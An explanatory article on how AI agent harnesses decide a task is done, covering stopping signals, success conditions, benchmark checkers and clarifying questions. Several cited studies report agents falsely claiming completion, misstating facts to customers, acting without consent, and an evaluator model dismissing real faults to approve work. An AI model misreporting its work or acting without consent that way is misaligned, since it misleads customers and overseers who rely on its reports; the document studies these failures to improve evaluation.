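# How language-model agents decide that a task is finished

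## The agent loop and the ways it can end

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts through tools and reads the results. The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the model its input, carries out the actions specified in the output, returns the results, and eventually ends the loop. Companies use these agents to write software, handle customer requests, operate websites and desktop computers, and control robots. All of them need a rule for stopping, and with a faulty rule an agent may stop before the work is done or continue after it is finished.

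*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one text, the prompt. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a specific function on specific inputs, such as listing the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt grows with every pass, until the harness has to replace the older part with a summary. The full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called the trajectory.

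### One task from start to finish

Take a customer of an online shop who has ordered the same water bottle twice, and who wants the second order cancelled and the money back. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents, wrote a shop policy that covers this request. An agent that follows the policy goes through roughly these steps:

1. The customer's message gives an email address and the request. The policy requires identification first, so the model calls a tool that looks up customers by email. The harness runs it and returns a customer number.
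2. The model calls for the customer's details and then for each of the two orders, one call at a time. The results show two identical bottles at $54.04. The second order has the status "pending", and the policy allows cancellation only in that status.
3. The model writes a message in place of a tool call. It names the order, says what will happen to it, and asks the customer to confirm the cancellation and the reason, "ordered by mistake". Nothing in the shop's database has changed yet.
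4. The customer says yes. The model calls the cancellation tool, and the order's status changes to "cancelled", with a refund to the original payment method.
5. The model writes that the order is cancelled and that $54.04 will reach the customer's credit card in 5 to 7 business days. It makes no further tool call.

A harness that stops at any reply without a tool call stops twice here, at step 3 and at step 5, because the two replies can't be distinguished by their form. Bolin notes that in Codex, too, the message that closes the loop often answers the request but may also be a follow-up question. In τ-bench itself, the simulated customer, not the agent, ends the conversation by emitting a stop marker. A program then compares the shop's database with the one correct end state.

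### Four facts that are easy to confuse

The success condition is the statement that must be true of the world, or of the run, for the task to count as finished. For the water bottle, it might be that the second order is cancelled, its refund is on the way to the original card, and the first order is untouched. Four facts are separate here: whether the condition holds, whether the agent judges that it holds, whether the agent says so, and whether the loop stops. A completion claim is the agent's statement or signal that the task is finished.

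In the run above, all four became true within two steps, so they look like one event, but some can easily become true without the others. If the warehouse had started processing the second order a minute earlier, the cancellation tool could have returned an error and the model could have written the same closing message anyway. The model would have claimed the task was finished and the loop would have stopped, but the customer would receive two bottles.

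Of the sixteen possible combinations, four matter most in practice:

| Outcome | Success condition holds | Agent judges that it holds | Agent says so | Loop stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | Yes, and an independent check confirms it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False success | No | Usually yes | Yes | Usually at once |
| Honest failure | No | No | No, it reports unfinished work | Yes |
| Success the agent never recognises | Yes | No | No | Only at a limit or when someone intervenes |

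The column for the agent's judgement is the hardest to fill in, because observers can only infer a judgement from the model's written reasoning, its next action, or progress reports. The accuracy of progress reports varies a good deal with the stage of the task.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports a case of false success. An agent had to repair a customer's mobile connection, and the benchmark required a speed of at least 200 Mbps. The measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, but the model called its "done" tool and the harness stopped.

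Software sometimes records a stopped run as a completed task. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the source code defines as having completed the current task. As Wang and colleagues point out, a run that stops this way halfway through is therefore labelled complete, although the same code has a separate status for agents that are stuck. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents its Copilot command-line agent, describes two separate events. One fires whenever the loop ends and means only that the agent has stopped processing. The other fires only if the model explicitly signals that it considers the task fulfilled, which it may never do in ordinary chat.

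A separate program or model can also test the success condition. A checker is a program that applies fixed rules. An evaluator is a second model that judges whether the work is finished, and a success detector is a model that judges from images, states or a trajectory whether a task succeeded. Any of these can pass unfinished work (a false accept) or fail finished work (a false reject).

The checker in τ-bench can accept a faulty run or reject a correct one. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by changing an order without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. The checker accepts such a run. It also searches the agent's messages for certain figures as exact strings, so an agent that wrote "54 dollars and 4 cents" where the checker expects "54.04" would fail even if it had done the work properly. In τ-bench these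 verdicts only affect a score. Where a verdict controls the loop, a false accept ends the run too early, and a false reject sends the agent back to work on a finished task.

### The signals that end a loop

The most common stopping signal is the absence of a tool call. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, defines an output as final if it is text of the type the developer asked for and contains no tool calls. This rule requires nothing extra and works for any task. Its weakness, noted at step 3 above, is that a question, a plan or a passing remark ends the loop just as an answer does.

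A harness can give the model a dedicated tool, named something like "final answer" or "done", for stating explicitly that the task is finished. The loop runs until the model calls it. The idea is about as old as the loop itself. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the pattern of alternating reasoning and action, and in the version that *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes, the cycle repeats until the model outputs the action finish[answer] or reaches an iteration limit. In 2023, AutoGPT and similar open-source projects ran such loops on open-ended goals with little supervision, and became known for repeating the same steps without making progress.

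A tool of this kind lets the harness distinguish a model that has paused from one that claims to be finished, and some harnesses respond differently to the two. When GitHub's agent works unattended and its loop ends without a completion signal, the harness inserts a message telling the model that it has not yet marked the task as complete and should keep going. The harness checks only for the signal, so it also sends this message to a model that has finished the work but failed to call the tool. Calling the tool doesn't guarantee that the work is finished, as the 27.5 Mbps case shows.

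A check from outside the model can replace or follow the model's claim that the task is finished. The harness may read the state of the environment and stop when a checker finds that the completion condition holds, or it may ask an evaluator after each attempt whether the task is finished, as the /goal command in Anthropic's Claude Code does. How well either method works depends on how often it accepts unfinished work or rejects finished work.

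The remaining signal is a hard limit on steps, tokens, time or money, which ends the run regardless of what the agent has done. Harnesses also stop for reasons unrelated to completion. For example, Vercel's AI SDK, another toolkit, leaves the loop when a tool call needs a person's approval. In a developer guide also titled *Running agents*, OpenAI tells developers to treat such approvals as pauses and resume the run later from the same state. OpenAI groups turn limits with failures.

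### What 17 frameworks rely on

Wang and colleagues studied how 17 widely used agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building harnesses, determine whether to continue after each turn. They examined documentation and source code in August and September 2026 and classified each framework by the signal it reads in ordinary use.

| What ends the loop in ordinary use | Frameworks | Number |
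|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's ready-made agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno | 6 |
| A dedicated completion tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) | 3 |
| A set phrase in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen | 2 |
| A signal from the model, kind not documented | MetaGPT, Mastra | 2 |
| A condition or event in the program's own state | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify | 2 |
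| A hard limit alone | Semantic Kernel (5 rounds by default) | 1 |
| Not determinable from the documentation | CrewAI | 1 |

In 13 of the 17, the model's output ends the loop. In three others, the program determines when to stop, and one of these only counts rounds. LangGraph could go in two rows, since it also lets developers write their own conditions. The researchers chose the frameworks for coverage rather than sampling them, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate for agents in general. They also read the source code of five other systems, most of which ship inside products for voice, home automation or coding. All five check whether the model has made a tool call.

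The likely reason is that developers have to write a new rule for each task if the rule checks the program's state, whereas "no tool call" works for tasks as different as cancelling an order and repairing a database.

Many of these frameworks also add a hard limit, which is sensible because a model that never produces the signal would otherwise never leave the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches agents' source code for feedback paths that can repeat costly operations without an effective bound, and applies it to 6,549 code repositories. The tool does not count an exit that depends on the model as a bound, which seems right for the same reason.

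A limit contains the damage but does not show whether the task is done. Wang and colleagues call it a "backstop, not evidence of task completion", and an example in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK documentation shows why. The task is to fix failing tests in one file. In turn 1 the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In turn 2 it reads the code. In turn 3 it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In turn 4 it reports the fix. A limit of two turns stops this run before the edit. A limit of three stops it after the tests have passed but before the report, because the closing message counts as a turn. Both runs end with the same error code, although only the second has fixed the bug. OpenAI's documentation says of the equivalent error that the agent could not complete its task within the limit. That is too strong, because the error shows only that the agent had not stopped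 by then.

How much does the choice of signal matter? Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 12 scripted two-step tasks, six times each, under different stopping rules, and read success from the state of the environment:

- With a rule that required a progress marker in every message and ended the session if one was missing, 40.8% of runs completed the task. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, and false claims of completion only 1.6%.
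- With the no-tool-call rule, 53.8% completed it. Another 45.5% stalled, because the model wrote a message where it should have acted and the simulated user had nothing to add.
- With a harness that read the environment's state and prompted the model again while work remained, 81.1% completed it.

The 81.1% success rate under the state-checking rule also depended on the wording of the repeated prompt. In an earlier test of the same rule, the prompt did not tell the model to use default values for missing details, and only 40.8% of runs succeeded, no better than with the markers. The user's messages under the other two rules already gave that permission, so 81.1% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. Still, checking the state correctly can only prevent a premature stop, and finishing the task depended just as much on the prompt the harness sent next. The comparison between the markers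 and the no-tool-call rule is also imperfect, because only the marker runs included the extra reporting instructions.

### Stopping too early and too late, defined

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both errors as part of a method for finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. The method turns the run into a graph of steps and expresses each type of failure as a logical condition on that graph. Some terms in the conditions are yes-or-no questions that a language model answers.

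Premature termination occurs when

$$\neg\,\text{goalMet}(output_{last},\ \text{endReq}(H)).$$

Here $H$ is the whole history of the run, $\text{endReq}(H)$ is the set of requirements for ending that the method extracts from $H$, and $output_{last}$ is the output of the last step. In words, the run has ended and its last output does not meet those requirements.

The opposite error, which they call termination miss, occurs when

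$$\exists\, n_f \in N_{output}:\ |N_{post}| > 0 \ \wedge\ \text{continued}(n_f, N_{post}),$$

where $n_f$ is a step that delivers a final output and $N_{post}$ is the set of the agent's steps after it. The agent has given its final answer and goes on reasoning or calling tools. A related failure, the step loop, occurs when a block of $k$ consecutive steps repeats the block before it without visible progress. That can happen before or after the work is done.

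These conditions are defined precisely in terms of the trajectory, but they do not check the state of the outside world. If the agent falsely reports that the order is cancelled, its last output may well satisfy $\text{goalMet}$. If it cancels the order and then looks up the status six more times before answering, the formula does not count this as a termination miss, because no final output came before the lookups. The paper's plain-language version (continuing "beyond task completion") would cover this case, though. Premature termination also includes honest failures and runs that hit a limit, since the formula does not depend on what the agent claimed. The conditions are hard to apply automatically, too. On 303 trajectories with deliberately planted failures of ten types, the method's answers included the correct type in 42 to 46% of cases.

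A definition tied to the success condition avoids the first two problems. Let $t_s$ be the first step after which the condition holds, and $t_e$ the last step of the run. If the run ends and there is no $t_s$, the agent stopped too early. Otherwise, $t_e - t_s$ is the termination lag, the number of steps the agent took after first meeting the condition. In the water-bottle run the lag is one step, the closing message. Measuring the lag requires something outside the agent that can test the condition after every step. Testing must continue after $t_s$ because the condition can stop holding. For example, an agent might meet the condition by canceling the duplicate order, then break it by canceling the original as well.

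## What makes a task finished: success conditions

The simplest success condition is a yes-or-no function $P$ of the final state. If $s_T$ is the state of the world when the run ends, the task is finished when $P(s_T)$ is true. For the duplicate water bottle, $P$ depends on two orders and a refund.

τ-bench scores runs almost this way. Yao and colleagues multiply the results of their two checks, $r = r_{action} \times r_{output}$, where each term is 0 or 1. The first comes from the database comparison and the second from the search of the agent's messages, so even this score depends on a little more than the database. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses airline tasks from the successor benchmark τ²-bench, keeps the rule unchanged. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but that judgement has zero weight in the score.

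A function of the final state is enough when everything that matters is still visible at the end. Often it isn't.

### Conditions on the whole run

Let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ be the states of the world during a run and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. A success condition may then include requirements of these kinds:

- Something must happen at least once: $\exists t\; P(s_t)$. If a robot has to press a bell, the scene afterwards may look the same whether or not the robot ever touched it.
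- Something must hold throughout: $\forall t\; Q(s_t)$. A traveller who moves a flight presumably wants to hold a valid ticket all along. An agent that cancels the old booking and then buys a new one may end in the right state, but in between the traveller has no seat.
- Something must not change: $s_T$ must match $s_0$ everywhere outside the fields the task is about. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the tests in AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks in nine apps, look for unintended changes as well as completion. τ-bench gets the same protection by comparing the whole database.
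- The agent must reach the result in a permitted way. For example, if $a_t$ changes a booking, the customer must have agreed to that change at some earlier step $u < t$.

These requirements affect stopping differently. Later steps can undo a final-state condition, but they can't change the fact that the robot has pressed a bell. Breaking a rule about consent is also permanent. If the agent cancelled a booking without asking, no further work can make it true that it asked first, so a harness that loops until the full condition holds would run to its limit without succeeding. The agent can still repair the damage, but it can correctly report only that the task failed. It makes more sense to enforce such rules before the action than to discover the breach at the end.

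### One booking change, written out

One airline task in τ-bench involves a customer with a business-class trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia on May 23, bought for $2,787 with a gift card. The customer wants the cheapest economy trip on the following day, and would accept Newark in place of Philadelphia. Together with the airline policy that Yao and colleagues wrote, the request gives roughly this condition:

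1. The reservation ends up with the cheapest available economy itinerary on May 24, which consists of two connecting flights at $105 and $102.
2. The origin, destination and trip type are the same as before, and both flights are in the same cabin. The policy therefore rules out Newark, whatever the customer would accept.
3. The difference of $2,580 goes to a gift card or credit card. The policy does not allow a travel certificate here.
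4. The passengers, the customer's other reservation and all other customers' records are unchanged, and the agent has removed no checked bags.
5. Before the change, the agent identified the customer and the reservation, listed the details, and got an explicit yes to those details.
6. What the agent told the customer about times, prices and rules was true.
7. The customer held a valid ticket at every moment. Neither the request nor the policy states this, but almost any traveller would mean it.

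A program can test the first four requirements by comparing the database before and after the run. The other three depend on what happened during it.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes how an agent built on Kimi-K2-Thinking handled this task. The agent found the right flights but told the customer that the second one left at 5 p.m., although the search tool had returned 23:00. It also offered to refund the difference to a travel certificate, and the customer accepted. When the booking system rejected the certificate, the agent switched to the gift card without asking. The final database was exactly right and the benchmark gave full marks, but the customer would have expected the second flight to leave six hours earlier than it did.

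### What people mean, write and check

Three conditions are in play in a case like this: the one the person means, the one in the written instructions, and the one the checker tests. Let $I$, $W$ and $C$ be the sets of runs that satisfy the intended, written and checked conditions. The false accepts are the runs in $C \setminus I$, and the false rejects are the runs in $I \setminus C$. Every false accept comes from a fault in the checking, a fault in the writing, or both:

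$$C \setminus I \;\subseteq\; (C \setminus W) \cup (W \setminus I).$$

The same holds for false rejects with $C$ and $I$ exchanged.

An agent can follow every sentence of the τ-bench airline policy and still do something the airline may have meant to forbid. The policy bars flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it allows cabin changes on any ticket, including basic economy, and flight changes on all other tickets. An agent can therefore upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change its flights. A checker that follows the text will wrongly accept this run if the airline meant to forbid it, while a checker that requires a refusal will wrongly reject it if the airline is happy to sell the upgrade.

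Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy for a flight-booking task in τ²-bench. The model failed the evaluation as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The failing grade is a false reject if success depends on what the customer intended, but this is less clear if it depends on what the airline intended.

Such ambiguities are hard to remove task by task. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks in which loopholes or conflicts in the policy leave no unique correct outcome. For the next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, the maintainers revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. In two tasks that depend on the same clause, they left the clause unchanged and used the simulated customers' instructions to make allowing the workaround correct in one task and refusing it correct in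 the other.

Another case from Cao and colleagues shows a gap between writing success conditions and checking them. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel or change. The task's written requirements were that the agent must not cancel the reservation or change its flight. An agent built on GPT-5 eventually refused to do either and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permitted. The customer accepted, but the simulator put its stop marker in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking.

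The run received full marks because the database had not changed, but this was a false accept, since the customer left without the flight they had just agreed to buy. With one more turn, the agent would have made the booking and scored zero. That would have been a false reject, because both written requirements would still have been met.

### An audit of robot success checkers

Simulated robot benchmarks are harder cases, because the instructions are short and the checker has to infer physical facts from numbers. Song, Zhang and colleagues audited the checkers of three such benchmarks in November 2026, in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*. They call a false accept a "phantom success" and a false reject a "silent failure."

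Developers often validate such a checker on a scripted expert that performs the task correctly. This shows that the checker accepts one good run, but says little about half-finished runs or about good runs that look different. The audit looks for both kinds in four stages:

1. Read: a language-model agent writes down, from the instruction alone, what must be true for the task to be done. Separately, it writes down from the code alone what the checker accepts.
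2. Guess: the agent proposes up to four states on which the two descriptions should disagree. For each one it predicts the checker's verdict and names the line of code responsible.
3. Stage: the agent writes a short program that produces the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible, and runs the original checker on it.
4. Review: a separate model sees the instruction, pictures from several cameras and the verdict, but never the code. It decides whether the verdict is wrong and whether the state could really occur.

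Across 142 tasks the agent proposed 568 states, and the checker gave the predicted verdict on 183 of them. The review stage rejected about two-thirds of these, often because the state existed only while the program held an object in an impossible position. What remained, after removing duplicates, was 61 distinct defects:

| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom successes | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
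| Silent failures | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Tasks with a defect | 25 | 13 | 11 | 49 |

Two human annotators confirmed all 61 reported defects and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected candidates. Nobody measured how many defects the guessing stage missed, so the count of 49 defective tasks out of 142, about a third, is best read as a minimum.

One phantom success occurred in a task that required placing an object on a stand. The checker tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether both grippers have received the command to open. It does not test height or contact. In the staged run, the robot was holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand when the program sent the open command. The checker returned success on the next physics step, and the episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper.

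In another task the robot stacks three blocks. The stack can topple even when each block's overhang is within the tolerance. The checker accepted one such stack, which was falling within 60 milliseconds. The instruction requires a stack that stays up, but the checker tests whether the blocks were ever in position.

One silent failure occurred in a task where the robot has to put a stapler on a mat. A robot model did this and let go, but the checker rejected the result because the stapler was turned by 5°, and the instruction doesn't mention any requirement about its angle. Similarly, a checker in RoboDojo rejects an upside-down 8.

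All 17 defects with a missing condition were phantom successes, and all 15 with an unstated requirement were silent failures. This was inevitable because dropping a condition lets more runs pass and adding one lets fewer pass. Developers therefore need incomplete runs to find missing conditions and unusual but valid runs to find unstated requirements. Checkers that read an indirect signal, such as the gripper command instead of the fingers' actual position, produced both kinds of error.

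Stopping at the first positive verdict also removes the evidence of whether the robot would have finished the task. In ten RoboTwin defects, the benchmark recorded success while the robot was still holding the object. When Song and colleagues let those runs continue with the open command in force, the object ended up in the correct place all ten times, so the benchmark had only given credit slightly early. But it would have recorded an identical episode for a robot that never let go, and given credit for an unfinished task.

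Song and colleagues repaired the checkers by measuring contact forces, matching the conditions to the instruction, and requiring success to last for one second. They then scored the same runs with the old and new checkers. For five robot models on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed. The largest change was 9.1%, on RoboDojo, where they tested only the 11 tasks with known defects. They ran each task in ten layouts, so this is about 10 runs out of 110. The ranking of the models did not change on any benchmark.

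Scores on individual tasks changed far more. On the bell task, one model's score fell from 95% to 20%, because the original checker had accepted attempts in which the gripper stopped in the air above the bell.

### Corrupt success

The booking change with the wrong departure time is an example of what Cao and colleagues call corrupt success: the agent reaches the correct end state through a violation of procedure. They measure it by multiplying the benchmark's own score $U$ by six further yes-or-no terms:

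$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}.$$

In order, the terms require that the agent's actions complied with the policy, that its statements about the policy were accurate, that the actions it claimed match the actions it took, that it reported data correctly, that it respected the customer's stated wishes, and that it answered direct questions or explained why not. GPT-5 judged each term from the transcript, the policy and the task's correct answer. Three agents attempted every τ-bench task four times:

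| Agent's model | Retail, benchmark score | Retail, all six terms also met | Airline, benchmark score | Airline, all six terms also met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Mistral beats Kimi on the retail score but loses to it once the six terms are counted. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them, so false alarms were rare, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. All three models date from 2025, so current models may have different rates.

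The label covers faults that differ widely in severity, but the formula treats them all as disqualifying. In one serious case, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, a figure the agent had reached by making up the old price and estimating the new one. The system charged $209, and the agent did not go back to ask the customer. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which was listed as "regular", but still wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human colleague taking over. In a mild case, an agent stated a rule correctly but left out an exception.

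Some of these runs are hard to call successes. In one, a customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, which the policy did not allow. The agent found a different reservation, from Newark to Orlando, treated it as the right one and handed the customer to a human. The run passed because the correct end state was an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing would also reach.

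Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, distinguishes corrupt successes, which pass the benchmark's check, from false successes, which fail it. The two sets of runs are disjoint only because the benchmark's check is used to separate them. If the success condition includes consent to the price, the $209 upgrade is also a false success, because the agent reported it as completed.

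### Should only the end state count?

The main argument for judging only the end state is that it leaves little to opinion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because comparing databases removes subjectivity from the verdict. Agents can also reach the same result by many routes, and a checker that requires one route will reject the others.

An end-state check also catches some of the worst errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an agent that cancelled a reservation against policy during a smooth and polite conversation. A language model that read the transcript passed the run, but the run failed the database comparison. A simpler rule, which compares only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred, caught all 11 forbidden changes that human annotators had confirmed.

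Procedural checks also flag many trivial violations. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found in *Willful Disobedience* that 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs with perfect scores broke at least one procedural rule. In the wider set of runs by the same model, 449 of 723 recorded violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The policy forbids this, but probably few people would call the task unfinished because of it, so a checker that ignores the rule gives the right verdict.

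The best counterargument is that an agent can reach a correct end state by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without checking the date. The database ends up correct if the customer told the truth, but the same behaviour breaks the policy if they lied.

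Rabinovich and colleagues looked for such cases by working out from the policy what information each database change requires, then searching the earlier steps for a call that could have supplied it. Depending on the model, 8 to 17% of runs that changed the database lacked such a call, even where the end state was correct.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as part of the state. If the state includes a full log of the run, any condition on the run is also a condition on the final state, so the choice is which facts from the log to test. The case for including consent and truthful information seems decisive, because they are part of what the customer was supposed to get. A customer who learns that the upgrade cost $209 will not think the request was handled properly, even if the database is correct.

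How much a skipped check matters, by contrast, depends on what the verdict is for. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent should care a lot about near-misses, since the next customer may be lying. For a harness deciding whether to end one run, it mainly matters whether the cancellation was allowed, and the harness can still look up the date afterwards. For rules of form, Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers mark which instructions are mandatory and which are only guidance. The τ-bench policies don't mark this, so a checker built from their text cannot distinguish a missing confirmation from a badly timed message.

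## Success conditions for open-ended and underspecified tasks

In the booking change above, the customer's request and the airline's policy together determined almost every detail of the right result. Many requests leave much more undecided. This happens for one of two reasons, and each calls for a different stopping rule.

An underspecified task has a definite answer that depends on something the user has not said. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge answers, includes the request "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. With yearly compounding, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%. Once the user supplies the rate, anyone can check the answer.

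The result of an open-ended task can always be improved. For example, an engineer at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude to make a website for a Dutch art museum. Claude could not tell when the site was finished just by learning more about the museum.

An underspecified task has a success condition $P_\theta(s_T)$, where the user knows $\theta$ or could find it out, but the agent doesn't know it. An open-ended task has only a quality $q(s)$ that can always increase, so the condition "as good as possible" is never met.

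An agent facing an underspecified task can ask. Suppose its best guess is right with probability $p$, a right result is worth $V$ more than a wrong one, and a question costs the user $c$ in time and interruption. If the reply would settle the matter, asking pays when

$$(1-p)\,V > c.$$

If nobody is available to reply, the agent can state an assumption in its answer. "At 3% a year, the savings would be about 291,000" is true whatever rate the user has in mind, and the user can see what to correct.

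An open-ended task needs a quality threshold $\tau$, so that the agent stops at the first step $t$ where the quality of the current state, $q(s_t)$, is at least $\tau$. Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, called this satisficing in the 1950s. A satisficer takes the first option that meets an aspiration level instead of searching for the best one. In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

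### When agents ask, and what they gain

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' performance drops when an instruction lacks a detail, and how much of it they recover by asking a question. They took tasks from three benchmarks and deleted one or two pieces of information from each instruction, such as which file to use. They then ran agents on the shortened versions to see which gaps mattered. Some gaps made every run fail, while agents reliably filled others without help. The researchers discarded versions that had become a different task. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a complete request for all users. They kept 285 versions and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who answered only questions about the deleted details.

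On 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task in at least one of three attempts, because the researchers had selected tasks this model could solve. It solved 47% of the shortened versions without a tool for asking questions and 78% with it. With the tool, GPT-5.2 improved from 42% to 74%, but it asked questions in 97% of runs, even though agents could reliably fill the gaps in a fifth of the shortened versions themselves. On software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and solved no more tasks than it had without the tool, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose by 22 percentage points.

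The developer's description of the user also affects how many questions an agent asks. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told in its prompt that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was very busy. With the busy user, it kept about two-thirds of the gain in partial progress.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of missing information separately in *AM-Bench*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and ran five models in each of four harnesses three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average on the full instructions.

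| Instructions | Work completed | Completed within the constraints | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

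The last row is the most worrying result for a stopping rule. Agents that didn't know about a restriction finished as often as fully informed ones, and every finished run had broken it. The zero is partly due to the scoring, which holds agents to a rule nobody told them. Still, a missing restriction gives an agent less reason to ask than a missing goal does, because the run looks finished in every respect. Asking therefore helps least here, and Huang and colleagues sensibly advise users to state permitted actions and data access first.

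The two studies seem to disagree about vague wording. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" can be harder for agents than leaving the information out, because agents may confidently guess wrong. In Huang and colleagues' results, leaving the information out did more harm in all three categories. The estimates in the last column may explain part of this difference. When agents get answers, tasks with a missing goal overtake those with an ambiguous one, which fits the idea that a complete gap is easier to notice and more useful to ask about. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that one reply restores all the lost information.

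A user's answer to an agent's question may contradict the task. This was true of 9% of answers in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents with simulated users of different kinds. The agents also often asked for information they already had. Of their 609 questions, 53% were about something the user had already said and 24% were about something the user had left out. On tasks where the user wanted information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. On the same tasks, runs with a question scored higher than runs without one for four models and lower for five.

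An agent's choice of questions matters a good deal. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software bug reports, and the share of bugs an agent fixed fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure seemed to matter most, although the margins of error for the different kinds of information overlapped. They also found that users can answer questions about what they have observed, but not about things like the internal state of a cache. They used both findings to train a small model to ask questions. It helped the agent as much as GPT-5 did, while asking an average of 3.0 questions per report instead of 5.1. With its help, the agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs.

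Training can also make agents ask clarifying questions more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked them for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time, while other methods with similar asking rates were much less accurate.

### A harness that agrees on "done" in advance

The engineer at Anthropic had a different problem with the museum website, since no reply from the user could say when to stop. The solution was to split the work between two agents. A generator built the page, and an evaluator opened it in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique for the next version. Both received the same four criteria:

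- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and defaults.
- Craft: whether spacing, contrast and similar basics are sound.
- Functionality: whether users can find their way around and complete tasks.

The engineer weighted the first two more heavily because Claude already did well on the others. Each design went through 5 to 15 iterations, which could take up to four hours. After every critique, the generator either refined its design or started again in another style.

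For whole applications, the engineer added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The generator then worked in sprints, building one feature at a time. Before writing code for a sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what the engineer calls a sprint contract.

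After each sprint, the evaluator used the running application as a customer would and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint passed only if it met the threshold for every criterion. If the scores had been averaged, good graphics could have made up for a serious functional failure, such as a game not responding to the keyboard.

The test case was a program for making retro video games. The planner turned a one-sentence request into a plan for 16 features in ten sprints, including a sound system and an AI level designer that the user hadn't mentioned. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The engineer could play a game in the finished program, although one level had a wall too high to jump. A single agent given the same sentence cost less than a twentieth as much, but the characters in its program didn't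 respond to input. The engineer judged the results, which came from one run of each setup.

The engineer also reported that in early runs the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Correcting this took several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its prompt, and the evaluator still missed some bugs.

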